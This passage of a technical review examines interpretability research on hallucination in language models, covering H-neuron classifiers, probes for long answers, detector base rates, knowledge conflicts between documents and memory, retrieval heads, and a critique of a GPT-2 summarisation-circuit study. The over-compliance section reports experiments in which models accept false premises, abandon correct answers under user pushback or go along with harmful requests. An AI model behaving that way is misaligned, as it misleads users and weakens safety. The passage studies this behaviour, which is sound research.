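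Very few neurons survived, for example about nine of the more than 450,000 MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. The table gives the accuracy of classifiers built from these neurons, with the accuracy for the same number of random neurons in brackets. NQ-Open contains questions people typed into a search engine, BioASQ contains biomedical questions, and the last column covers questions about things that do not exist, such as a made-up medicine.

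| Model | H-neurons per 100,000 | TriviaQA | NQ-Open | BioASQ | Invented entities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 35 | 78.4% (61.7%) | 71.5% (56.1%) | 75.5% (59.4%) | 91.1% (80.9%) |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 1 | 81.0% (61.1%) | 71.3% (56.8%) | 69.5% (52.8%) | 86.6% (57.4%) |
| Gemma 3 4B | 10 | 76.9% (62.0%) | 70.7% (59.7%) | 71.0% (56.0%) | 71.9% (56.9%) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 18 | 83.6% (65.2%) | 68.6% (58.5%) | 72.0% (61.8%) | 95.9% (58.2%) |
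| Llama 3.1 8B | 2 | 70.1% (56.1%) | 63.3% (53.0%) | 66.0% (52.9%) | 43.1% (50.6%) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1 | 82.7% (68.4%) | 67.2% (58.9%) | 74.3% (66.9%) | 96.7% (69.6%) |

On the three sets of real questions, classifiers using the H-neurons were 7 to 20 percentage points more accurate than those using random neurons in every model. Since half the answers in these tests were false, guessing would score 50%. The classifiers also worked on the corresponding base models, so the signal seems to exist before fine-tuning.

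The results for invented entities are much less uniform. In Llama 3.1 8B, the H-neurons did worse than both random neurons and guessing. In Mistral 7B they reached 91.1%, but random neurons reached 80.9%, so most of that success depended little on which neurons the method selected. A question about a medicine that does not exist has no correct answer, so the acceptable responses were presumably refusals. Almost any set of neurons may be enough to distinguish a refusal from an answer.

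### The over-compliance interpretation

Gao and colleagues multiplied the activations of the H-neurons by factors from 0 to 3. They measured how often a model accepted a false premise (such as that cats have feathers), adopted a false claim from a supplied text, gave up a correct answer when the user objected, or went along with a harmful request. Amplifying the neurons generally made all four behaviours more common, and suppressing them made them rarer. The researchers concluded that H-neurons represent "over-compliance", a general tendency to satisfy the user at the expense of truth or safety. On this view, a model makes up an answer because the user seems to want one.

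This would explain a lot, but the experiment allows other explanations. Tripling activations can damage a model, which may make it worse at noticing false premises or defending a correct answer. Some of the curves rose and fell instead of rising steadily. The four tests also measured different things. Adopting a claim from a supplied text counted as a fault, although a faithful summary has to adopt the text's claims. None of the tests measured whether suppressing H-neurons makes answers to ordinary factual questions more accurate.

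*Detection Is Not Enough*, a small project on Gemma 3 4B, compares scaling H-neurons with scaling random neurons, a comparison Gao and colleagues did not describe. Scaling 38 H-neurons changed the result on the supplied-text test by 4.5 percentage points, while scaling random neurons made almost no difference on that test or the false-premise test. So the effect on compliance is probably specific to these neurons, at least in this model.

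In two studies, switching off H-neurons did not significantly improve factual accuracy. Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, scaled H-neurons in three models. Switching the neurons off changed the error rate by about 0.2 percentage points, and tripling their activations changed it by less than 0.1 points. Neither change was statistically significant. Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, switched off nine H-neurons in Gemma 3 4B, and the share of correct answers on TriviaQA fell significantly, from 49.6% to 47.2%. It should have risen if the neurons caused false answers. Switching off random neurons in the same layers gave 48.2%, so more than half of the fall was not specific to H-neurons.

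Cavus and colleagues say the result confirms that H-neurons have a causal role. The neurons probably influence something, but these two experiments give no reason to think that suppressing them would make a model more truthful.

### From one kind of question to another

Vaddi and Vaddi tested whether a detector trained on one subject, such as trivia, also works on others, such as law or medicine. They used six sets of questions and five models with 3 to 8 billion weights, training a classifier on each set and testing it on all six. The average AUROC was 0.783 on the set used for training and 0.563 on the others. The gap appeared in every model. The trivia classifier, which is closest to the original H-neurons, scored between 0.51 and 0.63 on the other five sets.

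Some classifiers ranked answers backwards. In Nemotron 4B, the classifier trained on computer code had an AUROC of 0.210 on moral questions. Vaddi and Vaddi suggest that the same neurons can signal an error in one domain and a correct answer in another. However, some of their tests used as few as 26 answers, so the most extreme values are likely among the least reliable. Classifiers transferred better between law and science, with an AUROC of about 0.7 in both directions.

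They conclude that hallucination involves different neurons in different domains of knowledge, but their six question sets differ in task as well as domain. The finance questions ask whether a sentence from the news is positive or negative, and the code questions ask whether a program has a security flaw. Giving the wrong label is hardly the same kind of error as naming the wrong director of a film. Their version of the contribution score was also different, because it kept the sign of the activation and did not divide by the MLP's total output.

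Cavus and colleagues kept the task the same and varied only the source of the questions, using TriviaQA, BioASQ and NQ-Open. In Gemma 3 4B, every classifier did better than chance on the two sets it wasn't trained on, with AUROCs from 0.626 to 0.868. The TriviaQA classifier did best, scoring 0.868 on the biomedical questions. Together with the original results, this suggests that the signal carries over between factual questions on different subjects but mostly not to other tasks.

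Even then, a detector may need new calibration. The NQ-Open classifier had an AUROC of 0.809 on BioASQ, so it ranked the answers fairly well. But its threshold for separating true answers from false ones was wrong for this dataset, and its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on true answers and on false ones, was only 54%. Anyone using it on biomedical questions would first need some labelled biomedical answers to adjust the threshold.

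### Causes or convenient correlates

The classifiers trained on NQ-Open and BioASQ each worked on the other's questions, yet their sets of H-neurons had no neuron in common. The TriviaQA set shared four neurons with the BioASQ set and one with the NQ-Open set, and no neuron appeared in all three. If false answers originated in H-neurons, training on different sets of factual questions should identify mostly the same neurons.

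The L1 penalty is one possible explanation. Suppose two neurons always have identical scores, and the classifier needs a total weight of 1 on them. The penalty is 1 whether it puts all the weight on the first, all on the second, or half on each, so the choice is arbitrary. If the second neuron's scores are always twice as large, a weight of 0.5 on it has the same effect as a weight of 1 on the first, with half the penalty. The classifier will then select the second neuron and drop the first, even if only the first influences the answer. An L2 penalty, which adds up squared weights, would spread the weight over two identical neurons, because two weights of 0.5 give a penalty of 0.5, while a single weight of 1 gives a penalty of 1.

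Cavus and colleagues found this situation in Gemma 3 4B. Of the 22 H-neurons they selected across the three sets, 19 had an absolute correlation above 0.7 with at least one unselected neuron. When they replaced the L1 penalty with an L2 penalty and took the same number of top neurons, at most a quarter of the original selection remained, and for NQ-Open none did. Resampling the training data also changed the selection, with two runs typically sharing between 45% and 69% of their combined neurons.

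In the *Detection Is Not Enough* replication, the most heavily weighted neuron had 1.65 times the weight of the next one but failed all six independent checks of its importance. With a weaker penalty, the classifier used 219 neurons instead of 38, and its accuracy rose from 76.5% to 80.5%.

If the signal is spread this widely, a large enough random sample of neurons should pick it up. Derogar Odolou, Nazari and Salehi (2026) tested this in *NeuroActiSep*, using three models with 7 to 8 billion weights. They measured neuron activity at the last token of the prompt, before the model began its answer, and selected the neurons whose activity differed most between questions the model would get right and those it would get wrong. With a few thousand neurons, random sets did slightly better than selected ones in all three models, for example 0.768 against 0.753 in Llama 3 8B. With 4 to 256 neurons,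 selected sets beat random ones from the same layers on TriviaQA, most clearly at the smallest sizes. Gao and colleagues compared H-neurons with random sets in this smaller range, which helps to explain why their selection looked so important.

H-neurons are therefore best understood as convenient correlates of hallucination, a compact way to read a signal that many neurons carry. Some of them may also cause hallucination, but the selection method can't show which. This hardly matters for a detector, but preventing hallucination by switching off a few neurons would require knowing which ones cause it.

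### Probes for long answers

If the signal is widely distributed, a detector may as well read the whole residual stream. That is what Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, did for answers of several paragraphs, in which true and false details occur side by side. Their probe gives every token a score while the model is writing:

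p_i = σ(w·h_i + b)

Here h_i is the residual stream at token i in a late layer, and training sets the weights w and the constant b. Such a probe is called dense because it can use every dimension of h_i. Running it adds almost no computation, since the model computes h_i anyway.

Labelling the training data was the expensive part. Claude Sonnet 4 searched the web for the names, dates, citations and other entities in thousands of answers and marked those it could not confirm. A person who checked 50 of these labels agreed with 84% of them. In a test with planted errors, Claude caught 80.6% of the errors but also marked 15.8% of the unchanged entities as false. These labelling errors limit how well a probe can learn and how precisely anyone can measure its performance.

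Obeso and colleagues compared their probes with semantic entropy, which samples several answers and measures how much their meanings differ. They also trained a stronger probe with LoRA, a technique that adds small trainable matrices to the model's layers. The table gives AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B. The last column shows how many of the errors the LoRA probe caught when it wrongly flagged 10% of the correct items.

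| Test set | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | LoRA probe | Errors caught by LoRA probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact (long factual answers) | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 72% |
| HealthBench (long medical answers) | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 71% |
| TriviaQA (short answers) | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 95% |
| MATH (mathematical solutions) | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 65% |

The medical and mathematical sets were not in the training data, so these probes transferred much better than the classifiers in the Vaddi study. Training on long answers seems to help. In Llama 3.1 8B, probes trained only on long answers came within 0.05 of the AUROC of specialised probes on short ones, while probes trained only on short answers trailed the specialised probes by about 0.10 on long ones. Results on trivia questions, which make up most of the H-neuron evidence, are a poor guide to performance on the long answers that people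 often ask for.

Probes also worked on text written by a different model, usually losing only 0.02 to 0.04 in AUROC. They therefore probably rely on factual knowledge stored in the model that reads the text, or on textual features that often accompany fabrication, rather than on a signal of fabrication inside the model that wrote it. Probes on larger reading models performed better, which fits the first explanation, although the LoRA probes on those models also had more trainable weights.

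An error that involves no invented entity is harder to catch. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, falsely connected Andrej Karpathy to a real paper. The annotation sometimes covered whole phrases containing such errors, but Obeso and colleagues did not design the probe to detect them.

Later work has tried to improve on linear probes. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) replaces the single weighted sum with a small neural network and reports better token-level detection. The NeuroActiSep experiments found a similar improvement for short answers. On TriviaQA, a small network that read the last layer of Qwen2.5 7B at the end of the prompt had an AUROC of 0.839, compared with 0.720 for a linear probe. However, Derogar Odolou and colleagues rescaled the inputs only for the networks, which may explain some of the difference.

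### How many flagged claims are false

Even with an AUROC of 0.90, how far a user can trust a detector's warning also depends on the base rate, which is the share of claims that are false. Suppose a detector flags 80% of false claims (its sensitivity) and leaves 80% of true claims unflagged (its specificity), which is roughly how accurate the better H-neuron classifiers are on trivia. Suppose also that it checks 1,000 claims, of which 5% are false.

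There are 50 false claims, and the detector flags 40 of them. There are 950 true claims, and it flags 190 of those. Of the 230 flagged claims, only 40 are false, or about 17%. In general, with base rate p, sensitivity s and specificity t,

share of flagged claims that are false = ps / (ps + (1 − p)(1 − t))

This problem does not show up in the tests of H-neurons because half of the answers in those tests are false (p = 0.5). At that rate, about 80% of the claims flagged by the same detector would actually be false.

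The LoRA probe does better, but it still raises too many false alarms when errors are rare. On long factual answers from Llama 3.3 70B, it caught 72% of the false entities while flagging 10% of the correct ones. At those rates, about 28% of its flags would be right if 5% of the entities were false, and 64% if 20% were false. For half of its flags to be right at the 5% base rate, the probe would have to flag fewer than 4% of the correct entities while still catching 72% of the false ones. As models make fewer errors, false alarms make up a larger share of a detector's flags if its detection and false-positive rates stay the same. This also applies to detectors for summaries.

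Obeso and colleagues tested the strictest use of the probe's flags, in which the model stops and responds that it doesn't know as soon as any token scores too high. On SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, Llama 3.3 70B without the probe attempted about 80% of the questions and got fewer than 30% of those right. The probe raised its accuracy on the questions it still answered, but reducing false answers meaningfully also eliminated about half of the correct ones, which the researchers consider impractical.

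A wrong flag matters much less if it only triggers a web search. In the example with 5% false entities, the LoRA probe would flag about 131 of 1,000 entities. Checking those would find 36 of the 50 false ones, and about 1.6% of the unchecked entities would be false.

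## When a document contradicts what the model remembers

Looking up a doubtful claim helps a model only if it then uses what it finds. Suppose a prompt contains the sentence "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" and ends with "The Eiffel Tower is in". The model can copy "Rome" from the prompt or recall "Paris" from its weights. Researchers call this a knowledge conflict. They can study it with the same tools as factual recall because both answers are single words.

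Whether a model should follow the document or its memory depends on the task. A faithful summary should follow the document even when the document is wrong. Jin and Harrasse, in *Towards a Causal Mechanistic Understanding of Language Models*, write that a model answering from retrieved documents should follow them, but that in ordinary conversation it should correct false information. A document can also be newer than the model's training data. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, give the example of Argentina, the men's football world champions until Spain beat them in the 2026 final. To name the current champions, a model trained before that match has to let the prompt override its memory, but doing so readily also leaves it open to false statements that someone plants in a prompt.

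### Two contributions to one choice

With invented numbers, suppose memory adds 4 to the logit of "Paris" and copying adds 5 to the logit of "Rome". If these were the only two words,

p(Rome) = exp(5) / (exp(5) + exp(4)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−1)) ≈ 73%

If the copying contribution falls by half, to 2.5, "Paris" leads by 1.5 and its probability is 1 / (1 + exp(−1.5)), or about 82%. The model now gives the remembered answer, although its memory is no stronger than before.

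Raising the memory contribution from 4 to 6.5 would also give "Paris" a lead of 1.5 and a probability of 82%, so the switch from "Rome" to "Paris" does not show which contribution changed. The probability of a third word can help distinguish the two cases. If "Berlin" has a logit of 3, it gets 23% of the probability when copying is weaker, but only 2% when memory is stronger.

### Heads that copy and heads that suppress copying

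The best-known copying components are induction heads, which Catherine Olsson and colleagues described in 2022. When the current word has appeared earlier in the text, an induction head attends to the word that followed it last time and raises that word's logit. In the Eiffel Tower prompt, an induction head would favour "Rome".

Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Competition of Mechanisms*, studied prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". GPT-2 small ranked the false answer above the true one in 96% of 10,000 prompts. The researchers used the unembedding matrix to measure how much each component added to the logit of each answer. Attention influenced the outcome more than the MLPs did.

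Two heads, in layers 10 and 11, accounted for about 70% of the attention heads' total effect against the false answer. They attended to the false answer and lowered its logit, but did little to raise the logit of the true one. When Ortu and colleagues multiplied these heads' attention to the false answer by five, the share of true answers rose from 4% to 50%. A similar change to three heads in Pythia 6.9B, an open model from EleutherAI, raised that share from 30% to 50%.

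Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, repeated the work and found a flaw in the data. The model was supposed to complete every prompt correctly when the false statement was absent, but GPT-2 small did so for only 5,179 of its 10,000 prompts. The main findings held in a corrected dataset. However, the repeated sentence mattered as much as the two heads. When the researchers replaced the second sentence with a question ("What company developed iPhone?"), GPT-2 small's true answers rose from 5% to 49.8% without any intervention. Changing the two heads as well almost eliminated the false answers, but more than 1,300 of the 4,329 prompts then got an answer that was neither the true one nor the false one. One would expect this if the heads suppress copying without strengthening recall.

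Some of the apparent recall may also have been copying. Over half of the original prompts were about vehicles or electronics, and product names such as "Honda Aviator" and "Microsoft Office 2007" contain the true answer. On most other subjects, changing the two heads left most answers false.

In Llama 3.1 8B, Dotsinski and colleagues found only one head that strongly promoted the false answer, head 20 in layer 27. Switching it off, or amplifying the two heads that most favoured the true answer, raised the share of true answers only from 15% to 22%. Larger models may divide this role among more heads, or the logit lens may miss the important ones. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (2025), another replication, reports that heads specialise by subject matter, and more so in larger models. Heads chosen on questions about companies may therefore have little effect on answers to questions about languages.

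### Retrieval heads in long documents

Copying from a long document requires finding the right passage first. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, hid a sentence (the needle) in thousands of words of unrelated text and asked the model about it. One needle described the best thing to do in San Francisco as eating a sandwich in Dolores Park on a sunny day. They gave each attention head the score

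retrieval score = needle tokens the head copies / all needle tokens

By this definition, a head copies a token if it gives that token more attention than any other and the model writes the same token next. A head that does this for nine tokens of a ten-token needle scores 0.9. In models from four families, only 3% to 6% of heads averaged more than 0.1. Switching off a few of these retrieval heads made models miss part of the needle, such as the park but not the sandwich. Switching off more made them invent an answer. In *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026), switching off 87 retrieval heads in the open model OLMo-2 reduced accuracy from 100% to zero, while switching off 87 other heads did not change it.

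Wu and colleagues also asked Mistral 7B about news articles too recent for its weights to contain the answers. Disabling the model's retrieval heads lowered its score by up to 23.1%. Answers it gave directly from memory hardly changed, which suggests that reading and recall depend on different heads.

The retrieval score misses heads that read one word and contribute another. If a document places a character named Yuki at the Eiffel Tower, a question about who has been to Paris requires the model to connect "Eiffel Tower" with "Yuki". Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, therefore measured what each head adds to the answer's logit from each position:

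contribution = attention to the position × (vector the head writes from that position · unembedding vector of the answer)

In their illustration, one head gives "Eiffel Tower" 30% of its attention but adds nothing to the logit of "Yuki". Another gives it 8% and adds 1.3 to that logit. The new score ranks the second head above the first, reversing the old score's order. The full score subtracts the amount a head adds to the logit when it attends to unrelated text of the same length, so a head that raises the answer's logit whatever text it attends to gets no credit.

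Removing the 50 highest-scoring heads from Qwen3 8B reduced its score on such questions from 0.401 to zero, while removing 50 heads chosen by the older method reduced it to 0.292. Recall of popular facts and simple arithmetic stayed near their normal level. On MuSiQue, a test that requires combining information from several paragraphs, accuracy fell from 55% to 8%. The new score's advantage is less consistent elsewhere. In the Gemma 3 models and OLMo-3.1 32B, removing the heads chosen by the older method lowered MuSiQue accuracy more.

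### Circuits for extractive question answering

In extractive question answering, the model takes its answer word for word from a document. In *On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering*, Basu, Morariu and colleagues (2025) looked for one circuit that answers from the document and another that answers from memory. They studied Vicuna 7B, Llama 3 8B and the smaller Phi-3, and repeated part of the work on Llama 3 70B.

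The researchers had Llama 3 70B write a passage for each of 1,000 factual questions. To make the models copy from the passage, they replaced the answer in it with a similar but incorrect one. For example, a passage about Vinson Massif, the highest mountain in Antarctica, placed it in Africa. To make the models use memory instead, they replaced the answer with a dash, so the passage read "Located in —".

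Basu and colleagues then used path patching, a version of activation patching that isolates a component's direct effect on a chosen target:

1. They run the model on the original question and passage and save all activations.
2. They run it on a corrupted version with a different subject and answer.
3. They put one component's corrupted activation into the original run, but hold every other component at its original value.
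4. They measure how far the probability of the original answer falls.

Suppose a head adds 2 to the answer's logit and also causes a later MLP to add 1. Ordinary activation patching at the head would lower the logit by 3, because the MLP would recompute its output. Path patching would lower it by 2, the head's direct contribution. The researchers scored each component as 1 minus the answer's probability after patching, ranked the components, and added them to the circuit in order until patching them together gave a high enough score.

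When the models answered from the document, about 10 attention heads were enough to reach a score of 0.95. Answering from memory involved more than 30 heads, and MLPs mattered more. Llama 3 8B was a partial exception, since its last MLP alone scored 0.9 on copying the answer from the document. Removing the circuit for answering from the document lowered accuracy on three standard question-answering datasets more than removing a random circuit did.

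These circuits consist mainly of components that act directly on the output. The researchers also searched one step further back and found components that influence the first group, but they found no practical use for them. The circuits therefore show which heads deliver the answer, but explain less about how the model identifies the right words in the passage.

### Attribution and steering with a few heads

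Some heads in the document circuit attend almost entirely to the answer's position. Basu and colleagues used one such head per model to show which sentence an answer came from. For every word the model writes, their method finds where that head attends most and selects the surrounding text. The method needs no extra run of the model and identified sources more accurately than asking the model for a citation or searching for the most similar sentence. It was less accurate when the answer depended on several passages. In Llama 3 8B, the score fell from 0.59 on one-step questions to 0.43 on five-step questions.

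They also tried it on 1,000 news articles, from which the models had to extract summaries. Deleting the sentences identified using the head changed the summary's probability more than deleting sentences chosen by other methods. This is some evidence that the head also matters for summaries, though only for ones that reuse the article's own sentences.

The same head usually attended to the answer's position even when the model answered from memory. A model that ignores a document may therefore have found the relevant words but given them too little weight. Basu and colleagues tested this on the passages that had a dash in place of the answer. When they multiplied the strongest attention score in each head of three layers by ten, the models answered from the passage 92% of the time, compared with 68% when they switched off the main MLPs of the memory circuit. Success here apparently meant writing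 the dash, which shows control over copying but doesn't give a better answer. Adding the sentence found by the attribution head to the prompt was more useful, and improved accuracy on ordinary questions by up to 9%.

### Whether the two routes are separate

Prompts that swap a single word may make reading and recall look more separate than they are. Basu's memory passages contain a dash rather than a conflicting answer, so the memory circuit shows how a model fills a gap, not how it recalls a fact despite a document that contradicts it. The two circuits could therefore differ partly because the tasks differ.

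The document heads and memory heads are only partly separate, although Basu and colleagues describe their overlap as low. In their lists for Llama 3 8B, 6 of the 14 document heads are also among the 83 memory heads, while chance would produce an overlap of about one, given the model's 1,024 heads. The overlap is 3 of 14 in Vicuna and 4 of 14 in Phi-3. The strongest document head in Llama 3 8B, head 20 in layer 27, is not on the memory list. Dotsinski and colleagues found a copying head in the same position in Llama 3.1 8B, so this head may specialise in copying in both versions.

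A head's role can reverse when the false claim comes with supporting text. In *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, Li, Chen and Tong (2025) removed heads from Gemma 2B and measured the change in the probability of the document's answer. They compared a false claim in one sentence with the same claim in a coherent supporting paragraph. The table gives the changes in percentage points for the four heads whose removal raised this probability most in the one-sentence version.

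| Head removed | One sentence | Coherent paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 8, head 0 | +18 | +4 |
| Layer 15, head 6 | +16 | +8 |
| Layer 9, head 3 | +13 | −17 |
| Layer 13, head 5 | +11 | −13 |

The last two heads made the document's answer less likely in the short prompt and more likely in the paragraph. Anyone who labelled these heads from the short prompts alone would have predicted the wrong effect on longer text.

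Li and colleagues also proved that a single head can do both jobs. In their two-layer transformer, the head in the second layer can attend to a word to copy or to a subject whose stored answer it writes. Let C_1 and C_2 be the attention scores for copying and recall, and C_3 and C_4 the strength with which the head writes each answer. Softmax makes the attention weights proportional to the exponentials of the scores, so the model recalls when

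exp(C_2) × C_4 > exp(C_1) × C_3

If C_3 and C_4 are equal, the larger attention score determines the answer. Removing this head would remove both abilities. The proof concerns a very simple model, but it shows that two competing answers do not require two sets of heads.

Mixed roles make steering harder but not impossible. In coherent paragraphs, changing the most helpful component raised the probability of the remembered answer from 3% to 12%, and changing the top three raised it to 24%. Changing the top ten raised it only to 14%, probably because changes in early layers altered what later heads did. Li and colleagues therefore run the model twice. They save the outputs of selected heads in an undisturbed first run and add scaled copies of them in the second. When Gemma 2B was given a coherent false paragraph, it gave the remembered answer 0.2% of the time without this method and 73.4% of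 the time with it, across six kinds of fact.

### Larger models and longer passages

Behavioural tests of larger models also suggest caution about one-sentence prompts. Fouilhé and colleagues tested 31 models, the largest with 32 billion weights. Larger models tended to rely more on memory, with a correlation of 0.53 between size and the share of remembered answers. This is partly because the smallest models could not say who wrote a book even without a conflict, so they had no remembered answer to give.

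The prompt's wording could matter more than the model's size. For Qwen3 14B, the share of remembered answers differed by as much as 95 percentage points depending on whether the prompt ended with a question or with "Of course, the capital of Poland is". Training the base model further had no consistent effect. It made remembered answers 20.9 points more common in the Instruct versions of Ministral 3 but 12.7 points less common in Qwen3.

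A coherent passage supporting the false claim made the document's answer more likely in all 31 models, by a median of 19 points. Coherence may not be the only reason, because inserting an unrelated paragraph about plant cells between the claim and the question raised Pythia 2.8B's rate of copied answers from 29% to 93%. In other model families, the same paragraph often lowered the rate, by up to 38.8 points in Ministral 3. Results from a single prompt format are therefore weak evidence of how strongly a model will follow an ordinary document.

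In *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) used passages with the original answer replaced, and kept only cases where the model still gave the original answer. In one of their two datasets, NQ-Swap, prompting alone made three models with 8 to 9 billion weights follow the passage in 14% to 23% of these cases. An earlier method that steers many SAE features at once achieved 49% to 70%. After noticing that some single features worked better than the whole group, the researchers steered each feature alone, recorded which others it activated, and kept those that many others activated. Steering only eight features in Gemma 2 9B, and similarly small sets in the other models, improved accuracy by an average of 18% over the best method that steers many features, with relatively small side effects on questions without a conflict.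 The answers were short, so the result does not show whether steering the same features would keep a whole summary faithful.

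## The search for a summarisation circuit in GPT-2

Studies of knowledge conflicts can identify heads that copy a word from a document, but a summariser also has to choose what to copy. Mishra looked for the components behind summarisation in the smallest version of GPT-2, which has 124 million weights and 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads. Mishra planned to fine-tune the model on news summaries, see which parts changed most, and treat those as the summarisation circuit. The evidence for a circuit is weak, mainly because a part can change during training without causing the behaviour.

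### What changed during fine-tuning

The training data came from CNN/DailyMail, a collection of about 300,000 news articles with human-written summaries. Mishra ran the model on the same articles before and after fine-tuning and used two measures to compare its attention.

Attention entropy measures how widely a head spreads its attention. If a_i is the weight that the head gives to token i,

H = −Σ_i a_i ln a_i

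Lower entropy means more focused attention. A head that attends equally to four tokens gives each a weight of 0.25, so its entropy H is ln 4 ≈ 1.39. If it gives one token 0.85 and the other three 0.05 each, H falls to about 0.59.

KL divergence measures how far the attention has moved from its old pattern P to its new pattern Q:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ_i P_i ln(P_i / Q_i)

The KL divergence is zero if a head's attention has not changed. If the focused head moves its weight of 0.85 from the first token to the second, its entropy stays at 0.59, but the KL divergence is 2.27. Entropy therefore measures how focused a head is, but not which tokens it focuses on.

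After fine-tuning, attention entropy was lower in 62% of the heads. Mishra interprets this as a shift towards the important content of an article, but a head that attends mostly to the previous word or to full stops also has low entropy. Fine-tuning on a different task might sharpen attention just as much, and Mishra did not test this.

Mishra named layers 2, 3 and 5 as the circuit because they had changed most, but elsewhere the paper reports the most dramatic changes in layers 5 to 8. The two heads with the highest KL divergence are in layers 6 and 10, if their labels follow the usual notation. The paper also gives layer 2 the highest divergence of any layer, at 0.024, but gives the most changed head a divergence of 0.85. KL divergence is never negative, so with 12 heads per layer, that head alone would give its layer an average of at least 0.85 / 12, or about 0.07. Mishra must have calculated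 the layer figures in some other way, which the paper does not explain.

### Training only three layers

Mishra then tested the proposed circuit by training only those layers. The method was LoRA (low-rank adaptation), whose two small trainable matrices, B and A, correct a frozen weight matrix W:

W′ = W + BA

A query matrix in GPT-2, which helps to determine where the heads attend, has 768 × 768 weights, or about 590,000. At rank 8, B is 768 × 8 and A is 8 × 768, so training adjusts only 12,288 numbers. Mishra applied these corrections to the query and value matrices of layers 2, 3 and 5, and compared the result with standard LoRA and with full fine-tuning, which trains every weight.

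The scores are in ROUGE, which measures how many words a summary shares with a reference summary written by a person. ROUGE-1 counts single words, ROUGE-2 counts pairs of neighbouring words, and ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts, with or without gaps. Researchers usually combine precision P, the share of the summary's words that are in the reference, with recall R, the share of the reference's words that are in the summary:

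F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Suppose the reference is "Police arrested two men in Leeds" and the model writes "Two men arrested". All three of the model's words are among the reference's six, so precision is 1, recall is 0.5 and ROUGE-1 is 0.67. ROUGE-2 is only 0.29, because "two men" is the only word pair the texts share. "Police arrested two women in Leeds" would have a ROUGE-1 of 0.83 despite the error. A good summary can also score zero. *Get To The Point* (See, Liu and Manning, 2017) gives the example of "smugglers profit from desperate migrants", which shares no words with the reference summary for the same article.

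| Model | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 without fine-tuning | 0.137 | 0.057 | 0.102 |
| Standard LoRA | 0.148 | 0.050 | 0.105 |
| LoRA on layers 2, 3 and 5 | 0.182 | 0.079 | 0.119 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.186 | 0.089 | 0.123 |

Training three layers achieved 92% of the ROUGE-1 improvement from full fine-tuning, while standard LoRA achieved 22%. Mishra presents this as validation of the circuit.

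However, standard LoRA presumably trained layers 2, 3 and 5 as well, so it could have learned the same corrections. It had four times as many trainable weights, and the model has 12 layers. Its ROUGE-2 score was even lower than the model's score without fine-tuning, which suggests the training went badly.

The training settings also differed. The targeted run used a higher learning rate and a batch size of 16, whereas the paper's general settings specify 32. On the same data, six epochs with batches of 16 give 20% more weight updates than ten epochs with batches of 32. The targeted model may have done better because of these settings rather than the choice of layers.

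### Random layers as a control

A fairer test would also train three randomly chosen layers with the same settings, but Mishra reports no such control. In other studies, random choices have often done about as well as informed ones. *CircuitKIT* (2026) tested various selection methods, mostly circuit-based, by comparing training the 30% of weights each ranked highest with training a random 30%. Over 16 combinations of method and model, the average difference in accuracy was −0.001. In *Beyond Static Snapshots* (2026), a model learning a scheduling task reached 39.8% accuracy with eight layers chosen by their activations and 40.7% with eight random ones.

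The choice of layers does sometimes matter. *Where to Adapt Matters* (2026) trained a small Llama model on mathematics. Training chosen layers gave slightly better results than training random ones on mathematics (52.2% against 51.4%). The gap was larger on commonsense questions (31.8% against 27.1%), which tested whether the model had kept its other abilities. *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (2025) selected layers much as Mishra did, by how much their connections changed in fine-tuning, and reports better results on mathematical tasks with these layers than with random ones.

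*Mechanistic Insights into LoRA* (2026) found a larger benefit. With 12 of a model's 36 layers trained, choosing the layers by path patching gave a perplexity 25% lower than choosing them at random. But training all 36 layers gave a perplexity of 5.75, far below the roughly 12.3 for the 12 layers chosen by path patching. In Mishra's experiment, by contrast, LoRA on three layers beat standard LoRA, which is another reason to suspect that experiment's settings.

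Even if training layers 2, 3 and 5 worked better than training random layers, this would show only that they are good layers to train. A layer's attention can change because its input from earlier layers changes, even if its own weights stay the same. A head that already copied names well before fine-tuning might hardly change, and a before-and-after comparison would miss it. Mishra acknowledges that limited computing resources ruled out causal tracing, and describes the targeted training as an indirect validation.

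The most striking change was in neuron 304 of layer 5, whose activation went from strongly positive to strongly negative. Switching it off in the fine-tuned model would be a simple way to test whether the summaries depend on it, but the paper doesn't report doing this.

### Copying the first three sentences

The fine-tuned models also may not summarise well enough to contain a summarisation circuit. *Get To The Point* reports a ROUGE-1 of 0.403 on the same collection for copying the first three sentences of each article. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, which introduced GPT-2, reports 0.288 for three random sentences and 0.293 for the largest GPT-2 without fine-tuning. Mishra's best model scored 0.186. Differences in scoring software or summary length may explain part of the gap, but a score below that of random sentences is no evidence that the model had learned to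 select important content. It may have improved mainly by learning the style or length of the reference summaries.

The first three sentences do so well because news articles usually begin with the most important information. A model trained on them can therefore learn to use a sentence's position as a substitute for its importance. Mishra found that head 9 in layer 5 came to attend to the sentences that open paragraphs, and interprets this as tracking the structure of the document. This pattern could equally be a positional shortcut. Moving an article's main point to the middle of a paragraph and checking whether the head attends to it there would help distinguish these explanations.

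### Specialised heads that a model can lose

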